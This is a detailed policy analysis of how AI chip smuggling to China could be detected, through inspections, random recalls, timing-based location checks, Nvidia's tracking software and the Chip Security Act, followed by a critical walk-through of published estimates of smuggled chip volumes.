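In document tracing, an auditor picks chips at random and follows their paperwork from the manufacturer to the building where they end up. This is cheap, and software could do much of the comparing. But smugglers can forge documents, and the paperwork gets hard to follow once a distributor sells the chips through one of many small resellers. Nvidia and the server builders are generally not liable when a reseller diverts chips unless they know about it, although the rules forbid them to avoid finding out. The method mostly catches American companies that sell directly to a prohibited buyer.

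On-site inspection is labour-intensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve it for high-risk exports. Inspectors also need to know what should be in the building. BIS's export filings record what has shipped over time, not what a site holds now, and its general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs, so an inspector who counts 900 servers may be unable to tell whether there should be 1,200.

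Inspections can also be staged, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. According to the indictment, the replicas carried manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against this by checking people's credentials, switching the machines on and using each chip's built-in cryptographic key to verify its identity. An inspection that skips the last two steps doesn't seem to deserve the high rating.

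Fixed cameras remove the need to travel, but their footage could be faked, because software can now generate a convincing live video of a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another and using cameras that sign their own footage. In a guided tour, staff carry the camera and the auditor asks them to do unpredictable things, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

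### Recalling a chip at short notice

Under a system of random return requests, BIS would keep a registry of chips and their owners, draw serial numbers at random, and tell each owner to send that exact chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would check the chip and send it back. An owner whose chip is in a Malaysian data centre could do this fairly easily, but one whose chip is in Shenzhen probably couldn't.

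The burden on honest owners should be small. Data centres already replace faulty chips, and a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. BIS could also lend owners a substitute. Avellar and Grunewald do not estimate the scheme's cost, but they suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

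Checking chips against a registry fails if an owner can pass off another chip, or a replica, under the right serial number. An owner given a week to respond to a check could also bring a diverted chip back in time, since a chip can cross Asia by air in a day. The registry would miss chips resold abroad unless foreign sellers and governments cooperated.

### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number from a known place. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied, and records how long the exchange took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

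Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, which puts the chip within 1,000 km. The chip is probably much closer, because cables do not run straight and some of the time was spent on routers and the chip's own processing.

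Grunewald, in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is roughly 1,900 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, a signal could travel at most 1,500 km and back in that time. Seoul is harder because Qingdao is only about 600 km away, so a reply would have to arrive within 6 milliseconds to rule out China, or within 4 if signals travelled at vacuum speed. Countries near China therefore need more landmarks. Even so, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide.

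A slow reply proves very little about a chip's location, because many things can delay a signal. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times farther from Seoul. Under the formula, a 356-millisecond reply means the chip is within 35,600 km, which rules out nowhere on Earth because no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart.

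Chips that have not been diverted will often reply slowly. When IAPS applied the strict vacuum-speed limit to real network timings, it estimated that chips close enough to pass might fail more than half the time. A slow reply should therefore count as "location not shown", not "diverted".

The test is quite robust. A smuggler who slows a chip's replies only moves it into the group whose location nobody has established. Faster private cables help a smuggler only to the extent that the cut-off for reply time is loose. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each extra millisecond the verifier tolerates allows a chip to be about 100 km farther away. A 10-millisecond cut-off works in Kuala Lumpur, where no Chinese data centre lies within 1,000 km, but is useless in Seoul.

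The more serious attacks bypass the timing measurement. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can reply as that chip from anywhere, and someone who takes over a landmark can report false times. In one study that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a chip's apparent position by about 700 km. IAPS concluded that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate delay-based methods. That is hard to reconcile with the later paper's high rating, which is supposed to cover state-backed buyers.

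Rajaraman and colleagues propose tightening the timing by building a 5G radio into the chip's package and linking it to a private cell at each approved site. In their simulations, the system rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away. But the system needs new hardware, so it would not help with chips already sold.

The check also cannot locate chips that are not running. A chip on a ship or a warehouse shelf has no power or network connection, so it cannot reply. The alleged Super Micro replicas would not have replied to a landmark, but neither would genuine servers in storage. A missing reply is useful only if a registry records when each chip should start reporting. BIS could then visit the owners of overdue chips.

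Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The highest annual estimate is about a tenth of BIS's $122 million enforcement budget.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, already does part of this. It is a free program that customers install on their own servers. According to Nvidia, it reports each chip's temperature, power use, workload and faults to an Nvidia cloud service, and cannot change anything on the server. It also checks a signed record every day showing that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered.

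That signed check identifies the chip that is replying but doesn't show where it is. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a way to locate chips by timing their replies to its servers. The signed check works only on Blackwell and Rubin chips, which leaves out the Hopper generation, including the H100 and H200. Leaving out Hopper may be a product decision more than a hardware limit, because a small team has demonstrated location timing on an H100, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. The foundation, which supports tracking, expects that a software update could reach chips already abroad.

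On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning companies whose business is renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say which models the requirement covers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed a penalty for companies that refuse.

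As Rajaraman and colleagues note, the operator also controls the computer that runs the program and can uninstall it. A company that is diverting chips has a strong incentive to do so. The program would therefore be most useful if Nvidia or BIS treated a chip that stopped reporting as a reason to investigate.

### Customers, cloud providers and private auditors

Exporters already collect buyers' details, such as names, addresses and financial statements. A stricter check would add each buyer's ultimate owners, directors and large shareholders, and the places where it will use the chips. Exporters would then search commercial databases for links to blacklisted companies. The check fails when the databases don't list a hidden owner, and it cannot show what happens to the chips after the sale.

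Audits of cloud providers cover remote rental, which location checks miss. The auditor would compare the provider's billing records with its logs of which customer had which chips. When Avellar and Grunewald wrote, BIS did not directly regulate cloud access, so they presented these audits as a tool for possible future limits. The remote-access rule has since set a limit of 12 million TPP, and an auditor could check compliance by counting how many chips a provider's Chinese customers can use at once.

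Ansari notes that providers already keep most of these records for billing, but each provider has records only for its own customers. A Chinese company could rent from several providers, so auditors would need to combine the providers' data, much as banks share information about fraud.

BIS has far too few officers to do all this, so IAPS wants private auditors to do much of it. BIS would accredit the firms, and exporters would hire them voluntarily or as a condition of a licence. No such accreditation exists yet. An auditor paid by the exporter it checks has a reason not to find problems. BIS could reduce that risk by assigning auditors itself and repeating a sample of their checks.

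### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some of these methods mandatory. As of early December 2026, it was close to becoming law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Senate then put it into its version of the annual defence bill.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the measure in the final bill, people familiar with the talks told Eastland (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress still had to release and pass the bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In November the administration had not endorsed the measure, according to The Korea Times.

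The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

The act would not necessarily lead to location tracking, though people often describe it as a tracking law. The options in a July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) include timed location checks, periodic audits, and periodic certification by an American company that it still controls its chips. Eastland's description of the final version, "location tracking or inventory monitoring", suggests that the choice remains open.

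Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. Such audits could have the same weaknesses as BIS's current checks, which are announced in advance and don't use a random sample. Commerce could fix this in its regulations without a change to the act.

### Objections to tracking

The chip industry's main objection is that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. The H100 demonstration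 and Nvidia's work on timing support Foster's account. "Untested" is still fair, because nobody has yet shown that the method works across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may be hostile.

Chipmakers would also have to pay for reporting and compliance. The estimated cost of timing checks is small, but an audit-based system would cost more, and honest buyers would pay most of that cost.

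IAPS responds to privacy concerns by arguing that a timing check lets owners prove roughly where their chips are without letting anyone into their systems. Supporters of the act put the typical accuracy at 50 or 60 miles, which is enough to identify most countries but not a particular building. Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia much more data, including how hard each chip is working, which a cloud company may not want its supplier to know. Location checks do not need this information, so a separate tool could leave it out.

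Nvidia objects on security grounds, saying its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund, which backs the act, replies that the text explicitly forbids them. But the wording it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring mechanisms such as a kill switch, so a chipmaker could still add one, and a later law could require one. Foreign customers have some reason to worry, because IAPS discusses disabling chips whose location can't be verified, and the design by Rajaraman and colleagues halts a chip that stops passing its checks.

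IAPS argues that tracking could benefit foreign buyers by reducing the need for restrictions on whole countries. So far, foreign buyers have not seen that benefit. In November 2026, many buyers in Southeast Asia became subject to a new licence requirement, and less than two weeks later Nvidia announced compulsory tracking for foreign cloud companies but not American ones.

### Measuring the diversion rate

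With random sampling, BIS could use these methods to measure how common diversion is, which its targeted checks cannot do. Suppose BIS had a registry of 200,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia and recalled 1,000 of them at random. Thirty do not arrive on time. Officers find that 10 of those were broken or stuck in customs and that the owners had diverted the other 20.

The estimated diversion rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, which would be about 4,000 chips. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.2% to 3.1%, or roughly 2,500 to 6,100 chips. If BIS found 40 diverted chips in the next year's sample, it could be fairly confident that diversion had grown, because a difference that large would occur only about 1% of the time if the rate had not changed.

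The margin of error holds only if officers select each chip independently. They could also check 1,000 chips by visiting 50 random sites and checking 20 at each, but smugglers tend to divert whole consignments. If either all or none of the chips at each site had been diverted, the visits would provide only 50 independent observations. Finding one diverted site would still give an estimate of 2%, but the confidence interval would run from almost zero to about 11%.

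Timing checks could make the sample more efficient. Suppose that 170,000 of the 200,000 chips reply fast enough to rule out China, and the other 30,000 reply slowly or not at all. BIS could then recall 500 of those 30,000. If 30 of the 500 had been diverted, the estimate for the whole group would be 6%, or 1,800 chips, with a margin from about 1,200 to 2,500. That margin would be narrower than the earlier sample's, with half as many recalls, as long as the fast replies were genuine.

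The calculation applies only to chips in the registry. A registry started in 2027 would leave out every H100 smuggled since 2022, unless BIS rebuilt the earlier records from manufacturers' sales files.

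## Estimating how many chips have been smuggled

A chip registry would count only the chips that went missing after it opened. To estimate how many were smuggled earlier, analysts have to extrapolate from known cases. The most detailed public attempt is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI computing. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure excludes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

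Epoch AI estimated this total in two ways. It added up known cases of chips being diverted from legitimate supply chains and then allowed for undetected cases. Separately, it estimated how many chips vendors inside China sell. Every smuggled chip has to leave a supply chain abroad and reach a buyer in China, so the two estimates should be about the same.

### From known cases to a total

The diversion list has 12 entries, drawn from indictments and news investigations. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them make up almost 90% of the computing power. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, accounts for another 111,000, because Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the company's chips in an audit. The other ten entries total about 30,000 H100e, and the smallest involves a college student with six A100s.

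Some of these allegations will turn out to be false or exaggerated, so Epoch AI assumed that about 80% of what the sources report is accurate. It then divided by the detection rate, for which its median is 25%. In other words, for every smuggled chip that anyone discovered, three more went unnoticed. By hand:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 902,000 H100e

This total is far above Epoch AI's own median for the diversion side, about 530,000, mainly because the hand calculation counts every chip in the two big cases as reaching China. Epoch AI assumed that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers got there, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Using the midpoints of those ranges reduces the list from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e, and the total to 612,000. The rest of the gap would close if a quarter of Megaspeed's missing chips, instead of half,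 reached China in the typical simulation.

The detection rate makes a much bigger difference:

| Detection rate | Total if every listed chip reached China (H100e) | Total with midpoints for the two big cases (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,256,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 | 612,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |

Changing this one guess from 80% to 10% multiplies the total by eight. The published interval for the diversion side, 180,000 to 1.6 million, spans a factor of nine, so most of its width could come from that guess.

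Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The footnote probably describes the actual model, because its median fits a lognormal distribution, which estimators often use for wide ranges. The median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the product of the interval's two limits, which is 24.5% for 10% and 60% but 28% for 10% and 80%. The discrepancy has little effect on the middle of the estimate, but raising the upper limit from 60% to 80% cuts the lowest plausible total of smuggled chips by a quarter.

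### What the simulation does

Multiplying the middle values gives a single total but doesn't show how far off it might be. To get a range, Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, works out the total, and repeats this thousands of times.

One run might use $1.6 billion for Super Micro, 20,000 chips for Megaspeed, 85% for accuracy and 35% for detection. The known cases come to about 165,000 H100e, and the estimated total is 400,000. The next run might use $2.2 billion, 35,000 chips, 75% and 15%, which gives 1.16 million. After thousands of runs, the median is the middle total, and the 90% interval is the range left after removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

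The simulation converts the analyst's uncertainty about the inputs into a range of estimates for the number of smuggled chips. It adds no evidence about smuggling, so if the assumed range for the detection rate is wrong, running the simulation more times won't correct the error.

### Counting from the Chinese side

Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so many vendors advertise openly and reporters can count them. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, used these counts to estimate smuggling in 2024 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Epoch AI adopted most of their method.

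The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the think tank's own search of three Chinese online marketplaces suggested a similar number. To allow for the true number being half or double that, Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150 vendors. They assumed that each vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. Taking the square root of the low end times the high end of each range, as before, gives middle values of about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips a year per vendor, or about 117,000 chips a year in total.

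That number depends heavily on a few big sellers. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggested that vendors sold about 200 chips a year on average, and they used that as the bottom of their range. If every vendor sold 200, the total would be 15,000. They set the top of the range far higher because reporters had also found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because a large, professional operation would be good at avoiding reporters.

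Epoch AI widened the range for 2025 to between 20 and 200 vendors because few journalists counted vendors that year. For April to July 2025, when Nvidia could not sell its H20 in China, it raised the maximum sales rate per vendor to 40,000 chips a year, since the Financial Times had reported that one vendor sold almost $400 million of chips in those months. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors and that end users arrange the rest themselves. Dividing the 117,000 chips sold through vendors by 0.82 gives a total of about 143,000.

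The width of the interval depends on how much vendors' sales rise and fall together. If each vendor's sales vary independently, the highs and lows mostly cancel out over 75 vendors, and the total looks more certain than it is. If a single random draw sets all the vendors' sales, the total can range from 15,000 to 900,000. Epoch AI chose a middle option that combines a market-wide shock with some variation between vendors. Its estimate for the resale side is about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

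### Blending the two sides

The combined median of 660,000 looks too high at first. Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion estimate of 530,000 than to the other estimate of 700,000, because indictments contain specific quantities. A weighted average of the two should therefore be below their midpoint of 615,000.

This happens because Epoch AI averaged individual simulation runs, not the two medians. Suppose each side could be 300,000, 600,000 or 1.5 million, with equal chances. Each side's median is 600,000. Pairing the possibilities gives nine equally likely averages, and the middle one is 900,000, because a high draw pulls the average up more than a low draw pulls it down. The interval also narrows, because an extreme average requires both sides to be extreme at once.

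This way of blending treats the errors on the two sides as unrelated. If both sides are roughly lognormal, independent draws with weights of 60% and 40% give a median of about 660,000 and an interval of about 290,000 to 1.5 million, which is almost exactly the published result. An analyst who doesn't know which model is better could reasonably use one model, chosen at random, in each run instead. The median would then be about 600,000, and the interval would run from roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million. The median changes little, but the wider interval suggests that the published one is a good deal narrower than the disagreement between the two sides justifies.

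### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 smuggled chips. Besides smuggling through vendors, they modelled a second route, in which a cloud company in South or Southeast Asia orders chips for its own data centres and secretly sends some of them on to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. They gave a 75% chance that only the vendor route mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both did, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

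The 20% figure now looks low. If the Super Micro allegations are true, bulk purchases by a supposed data centre company became one of the largest smuggling channels, although much of that volume moved in 2025.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, extends the CNAS figure to 2025. Its simulation gave a median of 312,000 H100e for that year. Adding the CNAS figure of 140,000 for 2024 brings the total to 452,000, with an interval from about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

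That sum mixes units. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100e, reasoning that smugglers would choose the best chips available. But about a third of the chips in the CNAS model are older A100s, each worth only about 0.3 H100e. Epoch AI therefore converted the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000. The table takes the CNAS figures from Epoch AI, which lists 136,000 chips instead of the published 140,000.

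| Median estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | – | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates differ less in the number of chips than in computing power. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 54% higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were B200s or B300s, which are much more powerful than an H100. The CNAS figure of 140,000 counts one year's chips, while the 660,000 figure counts two years' computing power, so the almost fivefold difference between them is not a measure of how much smuggling grew.

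### How independent the evidence is

Each of these medians falls well inside the other estimators' intervals, but this agreement is less reassuring because the estimates share evidence. ChinaTalk began with the CNAS number, and Epoch AI began with the CNAS vendor ranges. Both then used the Super Micro indictment and a Financial Times report that smugglers had moved over $1 billion worth of chips in about three months of 2025. The indictment alone led ChinaTalk to raise its median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, based on new information about smuggling that had already happened.

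The two halves of the Epoch AI model also share evidence. Five of the 12 diversion cases appear on its resale list. The Financial Times report repeatedly mentioned Supermicro products, but nobody knows how many of the servers behind its figure came from the Supermicro scheme. The overlap doesn't directly inflate the total, because the model averages the two halves instead of adding them. But if both halves rely on the same account, any exaggeration in it raises both, and averaging won't remove it.

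Vendors have reason to exaggerate their stock, since a seller who claims to have hundreds of chips looks more serious to buyers. Reporters managed to verify only 25 of the 70 distributors in the Wall Street Journal's count. In their marketplace search, Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for servers, averaging about 1,200 chips where sellers gave a quantity, and 75 for single cards, averaging about 400. That comes to about 98,400 chips if sellers who gave no quantity had as much stock as those who did. But Grunewald and Fist warned that some listings were probably fake or for counterfeit goods. Stock on one day also isn't the same as a year's sales, and if one vendor buys from another, the method counts the same chip twice. The estimate could also be too low, because the biggest dealers may not advertise at all.

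The diversion allegations are mostly unproven. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that prosecutors have specifically claimed that $510 million worth of Super Micro servers went to China, and that Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Counting only the $510 million, and nothing for Megaspeed, would give a total of about 190,000 H100e at a 25% detection rate. That is probably too low, because the indictment also alleges that the conspirators diverted most of the servers they had the company order, and one defendant has pleaded guilty since Epoch AI published its estimate. Still, the calculation shows roughly how much of the 660,000 depends on two disputed cases.

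### Where the 25% comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its figure partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that financial crimes are a better comparison than drug smuggling because smuggled shipments are easier to detect than to intercept. A drug seizure itself uncovers only the drugs seized, but investigators who catch a chip smuggler can also find earlier shipments in the invoices.

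That is a fair reason to expect a higher rate than for drugs, but it doesn't justify 25%. Using the corporate fraud figure instead would cut the simple total from 902,000 to about 680,000. Tax agencies can check their estimates by auditing a random sample of returns, which shows how much evasion ordinary enforcement misses. Chip enforcement has no equivalent, although BIS could create one by recalling chips at random.

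Applying a single detection rate also means assuming that big and small schemes are equally easy to find. If investigators had already found every scheme as large as Super Micro's or Megaspeed's, and 25% of the small ones, only the small cases would need scaling up, and the total would drop from 612,000 to about 225,000 H100e.

There is some evidence against that assumption. According to Grunewald, two people who know Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips to China. Most were H100s and H200s, so the alleged shipments total about 240,000 H100e, nearly as much as the entire diversion list. It is unclear how many of the chips passed through Megaspeed. If even half did not, a very large scheme stayed out of public view until after April 2026.

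A discovery like this is hard to add to the model. Suppose none of the 240,000 chips were already on the midpoint list. An analyst who adds them and keeps the detection rate at 25% gets a new total of about 1.4 million. But the discovery also means that investigators and journalists have found a larger share of the smuggled chips. An analyst who keeps the old total of 612,000 would conclude that the detection rate is now 56%. Both approaches are too extreme, and the evidence doesn't show where between them the answer lies. Keeping the rate fixed is the easier mistake to make, because it counts each chip found as about four smuggled.

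Nvidia's objection to the estimates also depends on the detection rate. A spokesperson described diversion as "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", with tens of millions of its chips in service in approved countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This may be consistent with the list of known cases, since 157,000 chips would be about 0.5% of 30 million, but it leaves out any diversion that never reached a court.

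### Estimating the total from two lists

In principle, analysts could estimate the detection rate from the cases. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Prosecutors find 20 smuggling cases and journalists find 15, and six cases are on both lists. The journalists therefore found six of the prosecutors' 20, or 30%. If they were equally good at finding all the other cases, their 15 are 30% of the total:

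total = 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50 cases

The lists contain 29 different cases, which is 58% of the estimated total of 50 and leaves 21 still hidden. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap between the lists. With three shared cases the total would be 100, and with ten it would be 30.

The method assumes that being on one list makes a case no more or less likely to be on the other. That is clearly false for chip smuggling. Prosecutors learn of cases from newspapers and journalists learn of them from indictments, so a case on one list soon gets onto the other. Big cases also draw the attention of both groups. Both effects make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

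Epoch AI's lists show how far off this method can be. The diversion list has 12 cases, the resale list has six with a chip count, and five are on both. The formula gives 12 × 6 ÷ 5, or about 14 cases, which would leave only one or two still hidden. Yet reporters counted dozens of active vendors in 2024 alone. The overlap is so large because both lists got the five shared cases from the same news stories.

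The formula can also overestimate the total. American prosecutors mostly reach people with some connection to the United States, while a reporter in Shenzhen meets vendors who have none. Their lists could barely overlap even if both were fairly thorough, and the formula would then produce an enormous total. Sellers who talk to reporters also often use false names, which makes it hard to match them across lists.

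Even a reliable count of smuggling cases would not show how many chips were smuggled, because two of the 12 known cases account for almost 90% of the computing power. Matching individual chips would be better, for instance by comparing serial numbers from seized servers with those from servers on sale in China.

### Did smuggling grow from 2024 to 2025?

The estimates could be more useful for the trend than for the total, because errors common to both years cancel out. Epoch AI's median estimate rises threefold, from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of smuggled chips rises by only about two thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000, and the rest of the increase is because the chips smuggled in 2025 were almost twice as powerful on average.

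The evidence that smuggled chips have become more powerful is quite good. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips only at the very end of 2024, so smugglers can hardly have moved many before 2025. The Financial Times then described the B200 as the most sought-after chip on the black market, and prosecutors allege that the Super Micro scheme shipped B200s from April.

The increase in the number of chips is less certain. The intervals for the two years, 66,000 to 440,000 and 110,000 to 751,000, mostly overlap. The vendor count is not evidence of an increase, because Epoch AI widened its 2025 range to reflect not knowing whether the market had grown or shrunk. The increase in the resale estimate depends on the higher ceiling for sales while the H20 was unavailable. That ceiling is plausible, since Chinese buyers had lost a legal supply, but it rests mainly on one newspaper's reporting.

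A rise in the detection rate from 20% to 33% would increase the number of chips known to have been diverted by two-thirds, even if smuggling had not changed. Investigators and journalists did pay more attention to chips in 2025. But cases take a long time to surface, which lowers the detection rate for recent smuggling. On 1 October 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, over servers worth more than $300 million that allegedly went to China in 2023 and 2024, as Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports. At $25,000 a chip, that would be about 12,000 H100s missing from the April list. If 2024 cases are still turning up in late 2026, many from 2025 probably have yet to appear.

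The quarterly figures for 2024 don't show when smuggling sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI split its annual total according to how many H100s Nvidia had produced one quarter earlier, which put 18% of the smuggling in the first quarter and 33% in the last. The steady rise through the year comes from this assumption about supply, not from observed smuggling.

Smuggled computing power very likely grew in 2025, mainly because better chips were available to smuggle. The number of smuggled chips probably grew too, but these estimates can't confirm that. They also can't show whether enforcement helped, because nobody knows how much more would have been smuggled without it.

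### Estimates that reach into 2026

None of the three models goes beyond the end of 2025, and the figures that cover 2026 are much rougher. The Institute for Progress used a figure of 276,000 smuggled chips for 2026, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). This figure comes from assuming that smugglers take 4% of the chips American companies planned to make, so it would rise with planned production even if smuggling stayed the same. It is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 for 2025, but this isn't evidence that smuggling has levelled off.

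In November 2026, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China in recent years, not counting compliant chips such as the H20. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this into about 2.1 million chips if all were H200s, or 1.5 million if all were B200s. That would be 2.1 million to about 3.8 million H100e of computing power, several times the 660,000.

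The gap may be smaller than it looks. The conversion assumes that the 1.5 gigawatts is the rated power of the chips alone. If it also includes servers, network equipment and cooling, and these double the power per chip, the estimate falls to between 1.1 million and 1.9 million H100e, which overlaps the 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate also covers most of another year. SemiAnalysis disclosed neither its chip count nor the mix of models, so outsiders can't check the conversion. The firm also said that the Commerce Department had reached a similar conclusion but, as Thomas points out in *SemiAnalysis Suspects US Intelligence Role in Jensen Huang’s Exit*, offered no evidence.

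Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reported in October that US officials had given Bloomberg a lower estimate, that more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Since that is a minimum, it is compatible with all of the estimates. A claim that two million chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 is harder to accept. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* attributes it to Epoch AI, but Epoch's April report gives a median of 466,000 chips for those years and an upper limit of about 1.1 million.

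None of these figures shows whether smuggling is now rising or falling. In April, Epoch AI thought it might fall, because the US had loosened its rules and investigators had broken up several large operations. But legal sales have replaced little of the black market so far. Grunewald estimated in November that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since the US government allowed their sale.

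Black-market prices might give an earlier signal than case counts, because they don't depend on the detection rate. In 2024, according to Grunewald and Fist, smuggled chips cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States, and buyers waited only weeks. By July 2026, prices had doubled within a few months, according to a Financial Times report cited by Expansión. Tighter enforcement would push prices up, but so would stronger demand. Tom's Hardware reports that even servers with five-year-old A100s have tripled in price. A more useful measure is the premium, the difference between a chip's price in China and its price elsewhere. If the premium rises, smugglers are probably finding it harder to meet demand, though they may still be moving more chips than before.

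## Tracing chips through shipping, inventory and purchasing records

Estimates of smuggling start from known cases, and some of the largest were discovered through paperwork before anyone confessed or was arrested. Analysts check whether a buyer can show the chips delivered to it, compare customs figures between countries, and read what Chinese buyers publish about their purchases.

### The inventory gap

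The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, does this kind of bookkeeping routinely. A plant reports how much uranium or plutonium it held at the start of a period, how much it received and shipped, and how much it holds at the end. The agency then calculates:

inventory gap = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

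Suppose a data centre starts the year with 2,000 chips, receives 5,000 and sells 1,000. It should have 6,000. If an inspector finds 5,400, the other 600 are unaccounted for.

A plutonium plant's records rarely match its measured inventory exactly, because the plant weighs powders and liquids on slightly inaccurate scales. Chips are whole objects with serial numbers, so an honest owner with good records should be able to account for every one.

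The formula's biggest public test is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company on Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. Alice Huang founded it in 2023 out of a subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia and rented chips in Malaysia and Indonesia to clients such as the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported about 800 times that amount in Nvidia hardware.

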